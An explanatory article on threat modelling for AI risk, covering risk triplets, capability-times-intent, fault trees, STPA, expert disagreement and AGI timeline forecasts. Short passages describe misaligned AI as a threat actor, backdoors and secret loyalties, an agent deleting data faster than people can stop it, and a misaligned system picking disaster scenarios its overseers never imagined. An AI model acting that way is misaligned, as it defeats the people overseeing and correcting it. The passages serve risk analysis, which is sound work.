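# Threat modelling for AI systems when experts disagree about capability and intent

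## What a threat model is and why AI makes one hard to build

A threat model is a structured account of how a harm could come about, including who or what could cause it, the steps involved, how likely it is and how large it would be. Computer security engineers write threat models to find weak points in software before attackers do. Intelligence agencies do something similar when they ask what a hostile state could do and whether it intends to. AI developers, governments and research institutes have since adopted the method for advanced AI systems, to learn which of a new model's abilities could contribute to serious harm and which safeguards should be in place before people get access to it.

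These fields use slightly different vocabularies. Some of what looks like disagreement about AI risk comes from people using the same word to mean different things, so the definitions come first.

### Two meanings of the phrase

In computer security, an engineer building a threat model starts with a system to protect, such as a banking app, and describes who might attack it, how they might do so, and what defences it has. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* defines the activity as analysing representations of a system, such as a diagram, to highlight concerns about its security and privacy.

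In AI safety, a threat model usually starts from a capability, which is something an actor or an AI system can do. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) use the term for an explanation of how a capability leads to harm, together with an estimate of the harm's size or probability, and they note that the security usage is different. They want such an explanation because a developer who tests a model for hacking skill can't tell from the score alone whether the model is safe to release. Someone also has to work out how the score relates to real-world damage.

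The two senses can be combined. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes threat actors and their motives, as security threat models do, then examines what those actors could do with a given AI model that they could not do with existing tools. The answer helps set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which stated safeguards must be in place.

Even the word "threat" is ambiguous. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* treats a threat in technology as an action that can cause harm, but notes that some security communities use the word for whoever carries it out. "Threat actor" is a clearer term for the person, group, state or AI system whose actions would cause the harm.

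The best-known guide to threat modelling is a set of four questions by Adam Shostack, a security consultant who earlier led the design of a threat modelling tool at Microsoft. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains why their wording matters. "What are we working on?" sets the scope, and Shostack prefers it to "What are we building?", which would bring in every part of the system that already exists. "What can go wrong?" is deliberately loose so that executives and engineers can both answer without arguing over jargon. He asks "What are we going to do about it?" rather than how to fix it because a team may decide to accept a risk or transfer it to someone else. The last question, "Did we do a good job?", covers whether the work was both effective and efficient.

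The first and last questions are harder to answer for an AI model. A general-purpose model has no single use, and its developer cannot list everyone who will connect it to something else. To judge whether the team did a good job, Shostack suggests watching for fewer or milder problems over time in penetration tests (attacks staged to find weaknesses) and incident reports. This doesn't work for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there are no such problems to count.

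### Scenario, likelihood and consequence

A list of things that can go wrong does not show how much to worry about each. The standard answer comes from engineers who worked on nuclear power. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

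R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common definition of risk as probability *times* consequence and preferred probability *and* consequence. A one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing $10 billion both have an expected loss of $1 million, but a company could absorb the first loss and might not survive the second. So they kept the full list, sorted it by damage and added up the probabilities from the worst case downwards. The resulting curve shows, for each level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much. An analyst who is unsure about the curve draws a family of curves.

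They also separated a hazard, which is a source of danger, from a risk, which includes the chance that the danger turns into damage. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it carries a large risk in a rowboat but a small one in a liner. A dangerous AI capability is also a hazard. Frontier safety policies are the documents in which AI developers say which dangerous capabilities they test for and how they will respond. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) criticize these policies for setting limits on the hazard without measuring the risk.

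The obvious objection to the triplets, which critics of an American reactor safety study made at the time, is that the list of scenarios is infinite, so the worst one may be missing. Kaplan and Garrick replied that the analyst should add a category called "other" and give it a probability like any other entry, using the evidence that nothing in it has happened yet. That is a fair answer for a technology with many years of operating experience, but a weaker one for AI.

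### Capability times intent

A reactor accident involves no intent, but the likelihood of deliberate harm depends on both an actor's capability and intent, meaning whether the actor would use that capability to do harm. Intent is usually called willingness in people and propensity in AI systems.

The political scientist J. David Singer put the pair into a formula in 1958:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

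Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the formula to Singer's argument about Cold War disarmament. Singer proposed handing weapons over to the United Nations, which would have reduced capability. According to Greenhough, intent went to zero instead, when the Soviet Union fell. The pairing of capability and intent is older than Singer's argument, and Vandepeer (2011), in *Rethinking Threat*, found it in British and American intelligence assessments from the 1940s. He does not suggest that analysts ever multiplied the two factors; they used the pairing as a frame for thinking. The political scientist Richard Betts, whom Vandepeer quotes, pointed out that if either factor is zero, the threat is zero.

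Suppose capability is the chance that a group's attack would succeed if it tried, and intent is the chance that it tries in a given year. Multiplying the two gives the chance of a successful attack that year. With capability at 0.05 and intent at 0.04, the product is 0.002, or one successful attack every 500 years on average. If either number is truly zero, the product is zero, whatever the other number is. The chance of a successful attack is therefore zero for both a fanatic with no means and a superpower with no wish to attack.

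But both of Singer's factors are estimates. Suppose the analyst has seen no sign of hostile plans and writes down zero for intent, though she actually believes the group is 90% likely to be harmless and 10% likely to be the kind that would attempt an attack with a probability of 0.4 a year. Her average for intent is then 0.1 × 0.4, which is 0.04 again. Now a new AI model raises the group's capability from 0.05 to 0.5. With 0.04 for intent, the product rises tenfold, from 0.002 to 0.02, and if a successful attack costs $10 billion, the expected loss rises from $20 million to $200 million a year. The zero on her worksheet leaves out this threat and, worse, keeps the product at zero however much the other factor changes.

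Vandepeer argues more broadly that the formula was developed for clearly defined states and is too simple for anyone else. In July 2005, four British citizens with home-made bombs and no army for an analyst to count carried out the largest attack in London since the Second World War. Writers on intelligence have tried to improve the formula by adding opportunity and vulnerability, but Vandepeer notes that these supplement capability and intent rather than replace them. Capability and intent do seem worth keeping for AI, provided that nobody sets either to zero just because evidence is lacking.

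More recent models split the factors further. Murray and colleagues use the number of threat actors, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The first two factors still reflect intent.

Each of these numbers means little without a baseline, which is the level of risk without the AI capability in question. Uplift is how much access to an AI system raises an actor's chance of success, speed or reach above that baseline. People define the baseline differently. Murray and colleagues use threat actors who make little or no use of AI. Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents to assume no further improvement in AI, so their baseline includes attackers' use of today's models. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time without AI, 3% with existing models and 6% with a new one, the new model multiplies the chance of success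 by six against the first baseline but only doubles it against the second. Two experts who agree on all the facts could therefore report different uplift.

### What is different about AI

Military analysts have generally found capability easier to judge than intent. Warships, for example, take years to build and are hard to hide. AI capability can change within months, and developers often learn what their own model can do only by testing it. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting) for their study of computer worms. They asked when AI would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write a very powerful class of attack code. The median expert answered 2031 and the median superforecaster 2029. Claude Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic developed, then proved dramatically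 better than earlier models at writing such code. Halstead and Righetti do not think the condition in their question has been met, because no version without strong safeguards was public when they wrote, but they now call both forecasts conservative. A threat model based on either date would have needed revision within the year.

The record of past harm from AI is also thin. American aviation rules require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators can work with a figure like that because aircraft fly a great deal and investigators study the crashes. Murray and colleagues find little data on harm directly traceable to the use of AI systems, so there is little to check a threat model against.

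A few years without an event are weak evidence that it won't happen soon. Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes no prior knowledge, puts the chance of an event in the coming year at 1/(n + 2) after *n* years without one. That is 1% after 98 years and 20% after three. Three years without an AI catastrophe therefore barely change most prior opinions, though the 20% is not a serious forecast of one. The same goes for the "other" category. Murray and colleagues make an exception for biological weapons, where the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. But would-be attackers had weaker tools in those years, and we can't tell from the lack of attacks whether capability or intent was missing.

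A threat model also has to specify who the threat actor is. Most work on misuse assumes a human who uses the AI system as a tool. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), for example, sorts actors by six attributes, including technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity and money. These attributes are drawn from earlier work on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they suit human actors such as criminal gangs.

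They fit less well when the AI system is the one acting. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with hidden backdoors and secret loyalties in AI models, lists "misaligned AI" as a threat actor in the same table as nation states, insiders and terrorists. The AI's motive is goals that emerged in training, and like a malicious employee, it has direct access to the infrastructure and data used to train models. A terrorist in that table can only plant poisoned data in public datasets. A state that gets caught faces diplomatic consequences, while an AI system faces retraining or decommissioning.

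When a person uses AI as a tool, a better model raises that person's capability, and analysts can study the person's intent separately. But if the AI system is itself the threat actor, the same training process shapes both what it can do and what it tends to do. An analyst who estimates capability and intent separately and then multiplies them may be wrongly assuming that they are independent.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

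Because AI is changing fast and has a short record, the numbers in an AI threat model mostly come from expert judgement. Experts differ by years on timing and by orders of magnitude on probability. Calling all of this "uncertainty" conflates two different conditions.

An expert's uncertainty is different from disagreement between experts, but an average estimate can hide the difference. Suppose ten experts each put the chance of some attack at 25%, but would not be shocked to learn that the right figure was 5% or 60%. On a second panel, five experts say 1%, five say 49%, and all are confident. That panel also averages 25%, though none of its members believes that figure. The first panel is uncertain because it lacks evidence, and a good experiment might help all ten members. On the second, at least half the members are badly wrong or are answering a different question.

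Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with identical evidence must assess a risk identically. To show how assessments can differ when evidence does, they give the example of a man in Los Angeles who saw no danger in reaching into his mailbox because he did not know that someone had put a rattlesnake in it. On this view, the way to resolve disagreement is for people to share what they know.

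Real experts are harder to reconcile. Vandepeer cites Matthew Perl's comparison of American and British assessments of the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. The two governments shared a great deal of intelligence and agreed about Soviet capabilities, but they disagreed about Soviet intentions. According to Perl, the Americans inferred intentions from Communist ideology, while the British weighed several factors, including what the Soviet Union did. Sharing more intelligence would not have resolved the disagreement, because the two sides differed on what counted as a sign of intent. A situation is deeply uncertain when the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them.

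Experts can also agree on the total risk while disagreeing about its components. The groups in Halstead and Righetti's survey broadly agreed on the order of magnitude of the risk but disagreed sharply on some of its ingredients, such as how willing states would be to attack. One expert may multiply a capability of 0.8 by an intent of 0.05, and another 0.1 by 0.4. Both arrive at 0.04, but they would want different things done. The first would see plenty of room to lower the risk by reducing capability. The second would think it urgent to keep the means of attack from actors who are more willing to attack but mostly lack those means. It therefore helps to record each expert's factors and range before anyone combines them.

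### The order of the work

A finished estimate does not make the decision. Kaplan and Garrick argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation, only as part of an option with its own costs and benefits. Planning for AI therefore has to run from the scenarios through to the measures and the conditions for changing them:

1. Write out the scenarios, step by step from a starting event to a harm.
2. Estimate capability, now and over the coming years, against a stated baseline.
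3. Judge intent, in people and in AI systems.
4. Collect estimates and reasons from experts separately.
5. Combine the estimates and keep the disagreement visible.
6. Choose safety measures that do acceptably well under several forecasts.
7. Agree on triggers, the observations that will set off a stated action, and revise the plan when they occur.

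## Writing out the scenarios

The analyst's first job is to turn a worry into a scenario, a specific path from a starting event to a harm, with steps small enough to estimate. Many people worry that AI will help criminals attack hospitals, but that worry is too vague to assign a useful probability. One expert may picture a single clinic losing its appointment book, and another a month without surgery across a whole country, so they may give different numbers without disagreeing about anything.

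### Setting the scope

The analyst first defines the harm and chooses a unit for measuring it. The method that Murray and colleagues developed at the research organisation SaferAI measures the harm from cyberattacks as economic damage in US dollars. Dollars are easy to add up, but the total barely reflects the death of a patient whose hospital postponed an operation after a cyberattack. Other analysts set a minimum size for the harm. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center count an AI-enabled terrorist attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that some AI laws use the same thresholds.

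A scenario also needs a time period, since a 1% chance each year comes to about 63% over a century. Murray and colleagues look 12 months ahead.

Murray and colleagues next choose the actor, the target and the route of attack, using existing lists where they can so that others can repeat the exercise. For actors they use a five-level scale from the research institute RAND, which runs from hobbyist hackers to the most capable states. They take targets from government lists of critical infrastructure and routes from a study of real incidents. Together the lists give 560 combinations, far too many to model. The team drops the implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence sites, and favours those with a track record. It then picks scenarios in which AI could make attacks more effective, more numerous or new in kind.

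For the hospital worry, the scenario might be that, over the next 12 months, moderately skilled criminal groups attack hospitals in one country with ransomware, which makes files unreadable until the victim pays. The harm would be measured in dollars. This example and all its numbers are fictional.

### Working backwards and forwards

To build a fault tree, an analyst starts from the loss and asks what must have happened just before it. Here the loss is a hospital with its files locked and its backups useless. The attackers must have got into the network *and* spread through it *and* locked both files and backups. To get in, they could have tricked an employee with an email *or* exploited a flaw in a system connected to the internet. The analyst keeps splitting steps until an expert can estimate each one.

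An event tree works forwards from a first event, such as an employee opening the email, whereas a fault tree works backwards from a loss to its causes. The event tree branches at each point where things could go differently. Some branches end harmlessly because security software blocks the intruder. On others the staff notice late and have to shut the network down for days, and on the worst the hospital loses its files. Following the branches can show the analyst outcomes they were not looking for. Murray and colleagues work mostly backwards when they break down an attack's chance of success.

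Both kinds of tree suit harms that follow from a chain of separate successes or failures, but they are less helpful when every part does its job and the combination is still dangerous. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, is meant for such cases. The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. She then draws the system as a set of controllers that give commands to the parts below them and get feedback in return. For each command, she asks whether it would be unsafe for the controller not to give it, to give it when it isn't needed, to give it at the wrong time, or to continue it for the wrong duration. Finally, she writes out how each unsafe command could come about.

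Suppose a company lets an AI agent maintain its servers. The agent deletes a folder of old records, as instructed, but another team has just moved live records into it. A monitor raises the alarm within a minute, and the employee on duty responds within ten, as the rules require, but the deletion takes only three. The live records are lost even though each part of the system meets its specification. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes losses of this type, and singles out wrong timing and wrong duration as especially hard to deal with because AI systems can act so much faster than the people controlling them.

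An analyst can include "the halt command comes too late" in a fault tree only if she thinks of it first. STPA requires her to ask about the timing of every command. Her answers become design constraints, such as a rule that the agent may not delete anything faster than a person can stop it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives a more general constraint, that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy.

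*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies STPA to a published threat model for an AI system that might work against its developers. The analysis found causes that a less structured search might have missed. This result supports using STPA to check other methods, though it comes from only one threat model. STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so an analyst who wants them has to estimate the likelihood of the loss scenarios another way.

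### Putting numbers on the steps

For misuse, Murray and colleagues multiply their four factors:

Expected damage per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose 20 criminal groups each attack 10 hospitals a year, which makes 200 attempts, and each success costs $5 million. The probability of success comes from the tree. When an attack needs every step, the probabilities multiply:

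P(all steps succeed) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

When any one of several independent routes is enough, the attack fails only if they all fail:

P(at least one route succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If the deceptive email works 20% of the time and the technical flaw 10%, both fail with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the group gets in with probability 0.28. (Adding 0.2 and 0.1 would double-count the cases in which both work.) Once inside, the group spreads through the network with probability 0.1, and then locks the files and backups with probability 0.5. The whole attack succeeds with probability 0.28 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.014. At 200 attempts a year, that gives 2.8 successes and $14 million of damage.

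The OR rule applies only if attackers can try both routes. Murray and colleagues treat it as a separate case when taking one route rules out the other, for instance because a second attempt would expose the attacker. In this example, a group that had to choose one route would get in at most 20% of the time.

They estimate the number of actors and the number of attempts per actor separately because AI could attract new groups to the crime and could also let existing groups work faster. If a new model raised the number of groups to 40 and the attempts to 15 each, there would be 600 attempts and $42 million of damage, even though no single attack was more likely to succeed. A test of the model's hacking skill would not detect that increase.

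Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose half the groups are skilled. They spread with a probability of 0.2 and lock the files with a probability of 0.9, while for the others, these probabilities are 0 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.1 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.05. But only skilled groups reach the last step, so the true probability that both steps succeed is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the expected damage is about $25 million. An expert who is asked "How often can these groups lock a hospital's files?" will give the wrong number for the model, because the question has to be about groups that have already spread through the network.

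It is also easy to split a scenario into too many steps. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test of an AI model, and they show where a safeguard might help. But an expert who estimates "getting in" as a whole can draw on everything she knows about break-ins, including methods that nobody has written down, which she can't do if she estimates only two named methods. Every extra step also lowers the product of the probabilities. If the estimate for spreading already allows for detection, adding an "avoid detection" step with a probability of 0.5 counts detection twice and cuts the expected damage from $14 million to $7 million. Murray and colleagues therefore leave out steps that repeat an earlier way of failing or that the attack doesn't need.

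The sum also counts only attacks that fully succeed. Working forwards, the analyst finds that the groups get into 56 hospitals a year and spread through 5.6 of them. In half of those, the attackers lock the files. In the other 2.8, the staff stop them, but perhaps only by shutting down the network for several days, at a cost of $1 million each time. Those shutdowns would add $2.8 million a year, which the fault tree for locked files leaves out.

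### Finding the bottleneck

The bottleneck is the step that currently stops most actors from completing the scenario. In the hospital example, it is spreading through the network, where nine out of ten intruders fail. Doubling the chance of success at any of the three main steps would double the expected damage, but some steps have more room to improve than others, so it matters which one AI improves. With every step at its starting value, the expected damage is $14 million. Each row of this table changes one step and leaves the others at their starting values.

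| Step | Chance without AI | Yearly damage if the step became certain | Highest plausible chance with a new model | Yearly damage at that chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 0.28 | $50 million | 0.46 | $23 million |
| Spreading | 0.10 | $140 million | 0.50 | $70 million |
| Locking files and backups | 0.50 | $28 million | 0.60 | $17 million |

Suppose the developer has decided to hold the model back if the expected damage could exceed $50 million. Even the worst result on a test of how well the model writes deceptive emails would leave the estimate at $23 million. Adding the worst result for locking files would bring it to about $28 million, still below the limit. Only the test on spreading could change the decision by itself, so the developer should run that one first. If all three results were bad, the estimate would reach $138 million, so the other tests become worth running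 once the model does well at spreading.

Murray and colleagues use this reasoning to save their experts' time. In their cyber models, they don't estimate AI's effect on steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time, since even certain success would raise the risk by less than a fifth. They suggest finding the estimates that deserve more work by checking which uncertain number most raises the top of the risk range, or which disagreement between experts most affects the result.

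Other researchers define bottlenecks by resources. Rodriguez and colleagues, whose work on cyberattacks the SaferAI team draws on, count any step that takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources. The two definitions can pick out different steps, because a step may take a lot of resources but almost always work for anyone who has them. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because they are easier to combine than resources, which include money, time and knowledge. Resources seem the better guide when AI's main effect is to lower an attack's requirements enough for many more people to try it.

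Bottlenecks also change. If a new model raised the chance of spreading to 0.5, getting in would become the hardest step, and the developer would need different tests for its next model.

### What the list leaves out

These calculations cover only scenarios that somebody has thought of. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours attacks that have been common in the past. Experts suggested more novel combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with an AI-written worm, but Murray and colleagues reply that such cases are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That is reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, but less so for catastrophes, where rare and new cases may make up most of the risk.

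Expert review doesn't necessarily catch a missing scenario. To check their process, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. This is good evidence that an expert notices wrong numbers, though it comes from only one reviewer, and it doesn't show that he would have noticed if a scenario had been left out.

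The leak term in these models corresponds to Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. It is the chance that the harm comes about in some way the model does not include. Murray and colleagues set it to zero to keep their first models simple. In the hospital example, a leak of just 1% per attempt would raise the chance of success from 0.014 to about 0.024 and the expected damage from $14 million to $24 million. The leak matters more when the listed harm is rarer. If the listed paths to a catastrophe have a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the unlisted ones 1 in 10,000, about 90% of the risk comes from the unlisted paths. Zero is also an estimate of the leak, and almost certainly too low, although no data can settle the leak's actual size.

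Past records can also mislead about damage. Suppose 99% of successful hospital attacks cost $2 million and 1% cost $302 million, which gives the average of $5 million. With 2.8 successes a year, a ten-year record has about a three-in-four chance of containing no expensive attacks. An analyst relying on such a record would estimate yearly damage at $5.6 million instead of $14 million. Murray and colleagues say their own method probably understates risks like this and recommend modelling the extreme cases separately.

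People who worry about missing scenarios often cite the attacks of 11 September 2001, which the official commission blamed partly on a "failure of imagination". Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) applies the phrase to new technology. But lists of scenarios can also omit familiar attacks because they are unspectacular, and more imagination alone would not fix that. A researcher who interviewed 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram reports in Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that the group has used leading AI systems since 2023 to improve its weapons, tactics and security. This has not yet led to a mass-casualty attack of the sort AI developers plan for, but the small gains add up. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* likewise expects the effect of AI on terrorism to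 be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to treat conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

### Pricing imagined disasters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to extend the list. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has. The aim is to move events from the last group into the second. An agency would write a detailed story of an AI catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate its probability and cost. The agency would add the result to its running estimate of total risk, publish both, and start on another story. For planning defences, each story should include at least one point at which a different action would have averted the loss.

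The paper gives a formula for how much an analyst underestimates the risk by not doing this. The shortfall is (1 − π) × λ × ξ, where λ is the yearly rate of the imagined catastrophes, ξ is their average cost, and π is the probability that the analyst would have thought of them anyway. With one such catastrophe every 50 years, an average cost of $10 billion and π at 0.3, the shortfall is 0.7 × 0.02 × $10 billion, or $140 million a year. The formula assumes that the underwriters are right on average. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the loss estimates, but in that part of the model the errors cancel out. If vivid stories consistently led underwriters to exaggerate, more stories would make the total less accurate.

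The main protection against exaggeration is to keep the writers and the underwriters separate. A writer has an incentive to make a catastrophe gripping, while an underwriter who did not help write the story is free to call it nearly impossible. The paper considers the case in which the underwriters are as anxious as the writers. In that case, an analyst who ignored the story could do better.

The scheme is modelled on an exercise that the US Treasury already runs. Once a year, the Treasury sends insurers a description of an invented terrorist attack and asks what it would cost them. One year's scenario was a car bomb with radioactive material at a named street corner in Atlanta. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane, which hits data centres in Virginia, with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and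 Purohit (2026) propose a version for AI. They report that the Treasury has made 11 of these data calls, that at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond, and that the wider terrorism insurance programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

This is good evidence that insurers can price a disaster they have never seen. It is weaker evidence for the AI proposal, because the Treasury asks only about the losses if the attack happens, while an AI version would also need the probability that it happens. That probability is harder to estimate, especially for a detailed scenario. A bomb on one particular corner is far less likely than a radioactive attack on some American city, so somebody has to decide how many similar attacks each scenario represents. AI catastrophes might also spread across countries and industries in a way that a single bomb does not. Carpenter and his co-authors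 accept this concern, but reply that people also thought terrorism was uninsurable in the autumn of 2001.

*Dark Speculation* also raises a problem specific to AI. A misaligned system that knew which scenarios its overseers had imagined might choose one they had not. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some of the scenarios secret, although secrecy would make it harder for others to check and improve them.

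### Starting from the failure

The Belfer Center researchers used a pre-mortem, in which a group assumes that a project or policy has already failed and works out why. The failure they assumed was a major terrorist attack carried out with the help of AI. In his Harvard Gazette interview, Casper says that the likely kinds of harm (biological, chemical and cyber) are fairly predictable. He also expects the model involved to be either a poorly protected closed model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Developers of closed models can filter requests and watch for suspicious users. Those protections are hard to impose on a downloaded copy, and some users remove a model's refusals and upload the result for others.

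This gives threat modellers an account of how the attacker gets hold of the AI, which the usual lists of actors, targets and routes can miss. Even if a developer protects its own model well, the attack could still happen through somebody else's. The pre-mortem can't show how likely the attack is, because it starts by assuming that one happens. Casper says that "something's eventually going to happen" and sees credible risks within months or a year or two, if not already. But he says it is hard to name a date, and that the uncertainty is larger for biological and chemical attacks because there is less open research on them.

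### Risks that nobody owns

Companies sometimes leave known risks off their lists. Andrew Maynard, who studies how organisations deal with risk, calls these "orphan risks" in Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*. He compared the safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. According to Maynard, whether a risk stays in a company's framework depends on how easily the company can measure it, how severe it is, whether others can audit it, and how much managing it would disadvantage the company against its competitors.

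Maynard's main example is persuasion, the use of AI to change what people believe. OpenAI made it one of four tracked risks in December 2023, with its own scale from low to critical. In April 2025 the company dropped it from the framework, which by then covered only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and misuse investigations, but it published no thresholds for these. In May 2026 much of the same risk returned under the name "harmful manipulation", in a document OpenAI wrote to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Maynard sees little sign that the danger had suddenly grown in the meantime.

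Setting a minimum size for harms strongly affects which ones a company looks for. An attack that killed 60 people would count as major for the Belfer researchers but fall far below OpenAI's 2025 definition. Three thousand frauds of $100 million each would cost $300 billion, but an analyst who considered them one at a time would find none large enough to include.

Maynard's comparison shows that companies' lists change for reasons other than the level of danger. It can't show how large the orphaned risks are, and some may deserve their low priority. But the documents are public, so an analyst can compare a company's own list with the one regulators require and write a scenario for each risk that appears on only one.

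## How far apart the forecasts of AI capability are

In the hospital example, the greatest danger was a new AI model that would help intruders spread through the network. How soon the hospital has to prepare depends on when such a model will arrive. Experienced forecasters' answers to questions like this differ by two decades.

### Two sets of dates

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel consists of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters, who answer questions about AI every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results of a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile human professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90%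 of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. If it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

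It is easy to misread 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. But the date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The chance by 2039 is about 20%, and the even-odds date falls somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is rough, because the median probability and the median date may come from different people.)

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects much earlier dates for two milestones it defined itself. An Automated Coder is an AI good enough at coding that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and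 Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their medians for the Top-Expert-Dominating AI about a year and a half earlier. In its next update, the group described its dates as slightly earlier again. A third forecaster there gave a 60% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030 and an 80% chance that it would arrive by January 2035.

### Different milestones

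Some of the gap comes from differences between the milestones. AI could replace an AI company's programmers while still falling short of a good lawyer or accountant, and the panel's definition of AGI covers every desk job. A majority of the panel might also take years to agree that AGI had arrived. The AI Futures Project's dates also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, while the panel's question had no such condition. Someone could therefore expect an Automated Coder in 2028 and the panel's AGI in the 2040s without contradiction.

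That does not explain everything, because the second AI Futures milestone is close to the panel's AGI. AI Futures' third forecaster thinks a gap of five years or more between the two milestones is quite unlikely, after accounting for AI speeding up the production of computer hardware. Adding five years to Kokotajlo's or Lifland's date for the first milestone gives the mid-2030s at the latest, well over a decade before 2050.

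Asking forecasters about the same measurement is a better test of how much they disagree. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. The estimate depends heavily on the success rate. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR's margin of error for the 50% figure extended past 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data.

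The panel forecast when a model would reach a time horizon of eight hours at 80% success. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. The longest time horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Even if time horizons doubled only every seven months, METR's original estimate, they would pass eight hours after 17 months, in September 2027. So the median expert expected the trend to slow a lot, and differing definitions of AGI don't explain that. More questions of this kind would show which disagreements are real, and the answers would settle some of them within a year or two.

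### Whether the trend will speed up

Forecasters who agree about today's models can still disagree about how capability will grow. A doubling every seven months is a factor of 3.3 a year. *METR Time Horizons* describes METR's 2026 revision of its test, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and puts recent growth at about ten times a year, or a doubling every three to four months. Kokotajlo now uses a doubling time of four months and Lifland uses four and a half. Both previously used five and a half.

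Suppose that an Automated Coder needs 80% success on tasks that take a person a year, or about 2,000 working hours. This is Kokotajlo's figure, which he lowered from three years after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. The best score that METR had published by May 2026 was 3 hours and 6 minutes. Getting from there to 2,000 hours takes a little over nine doublings:

- At seven months each, the Automated Coder arrives in late 2031.
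- At four months each, it arrives in mid-2029.
- If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it arrives in mid-2028.

The last two curves are hard to tell apart early on. After three doublings, the accelerating curve is only about a month ahead, far less than the measurement error. More data will slowly narrow this disagreement.

The AI Futures Project now doubts that forecasts should be based on time horizons, because it is unclear whether any task length corresponds to an Automated Coder. It gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The simple version of this forecast assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus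 one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months.

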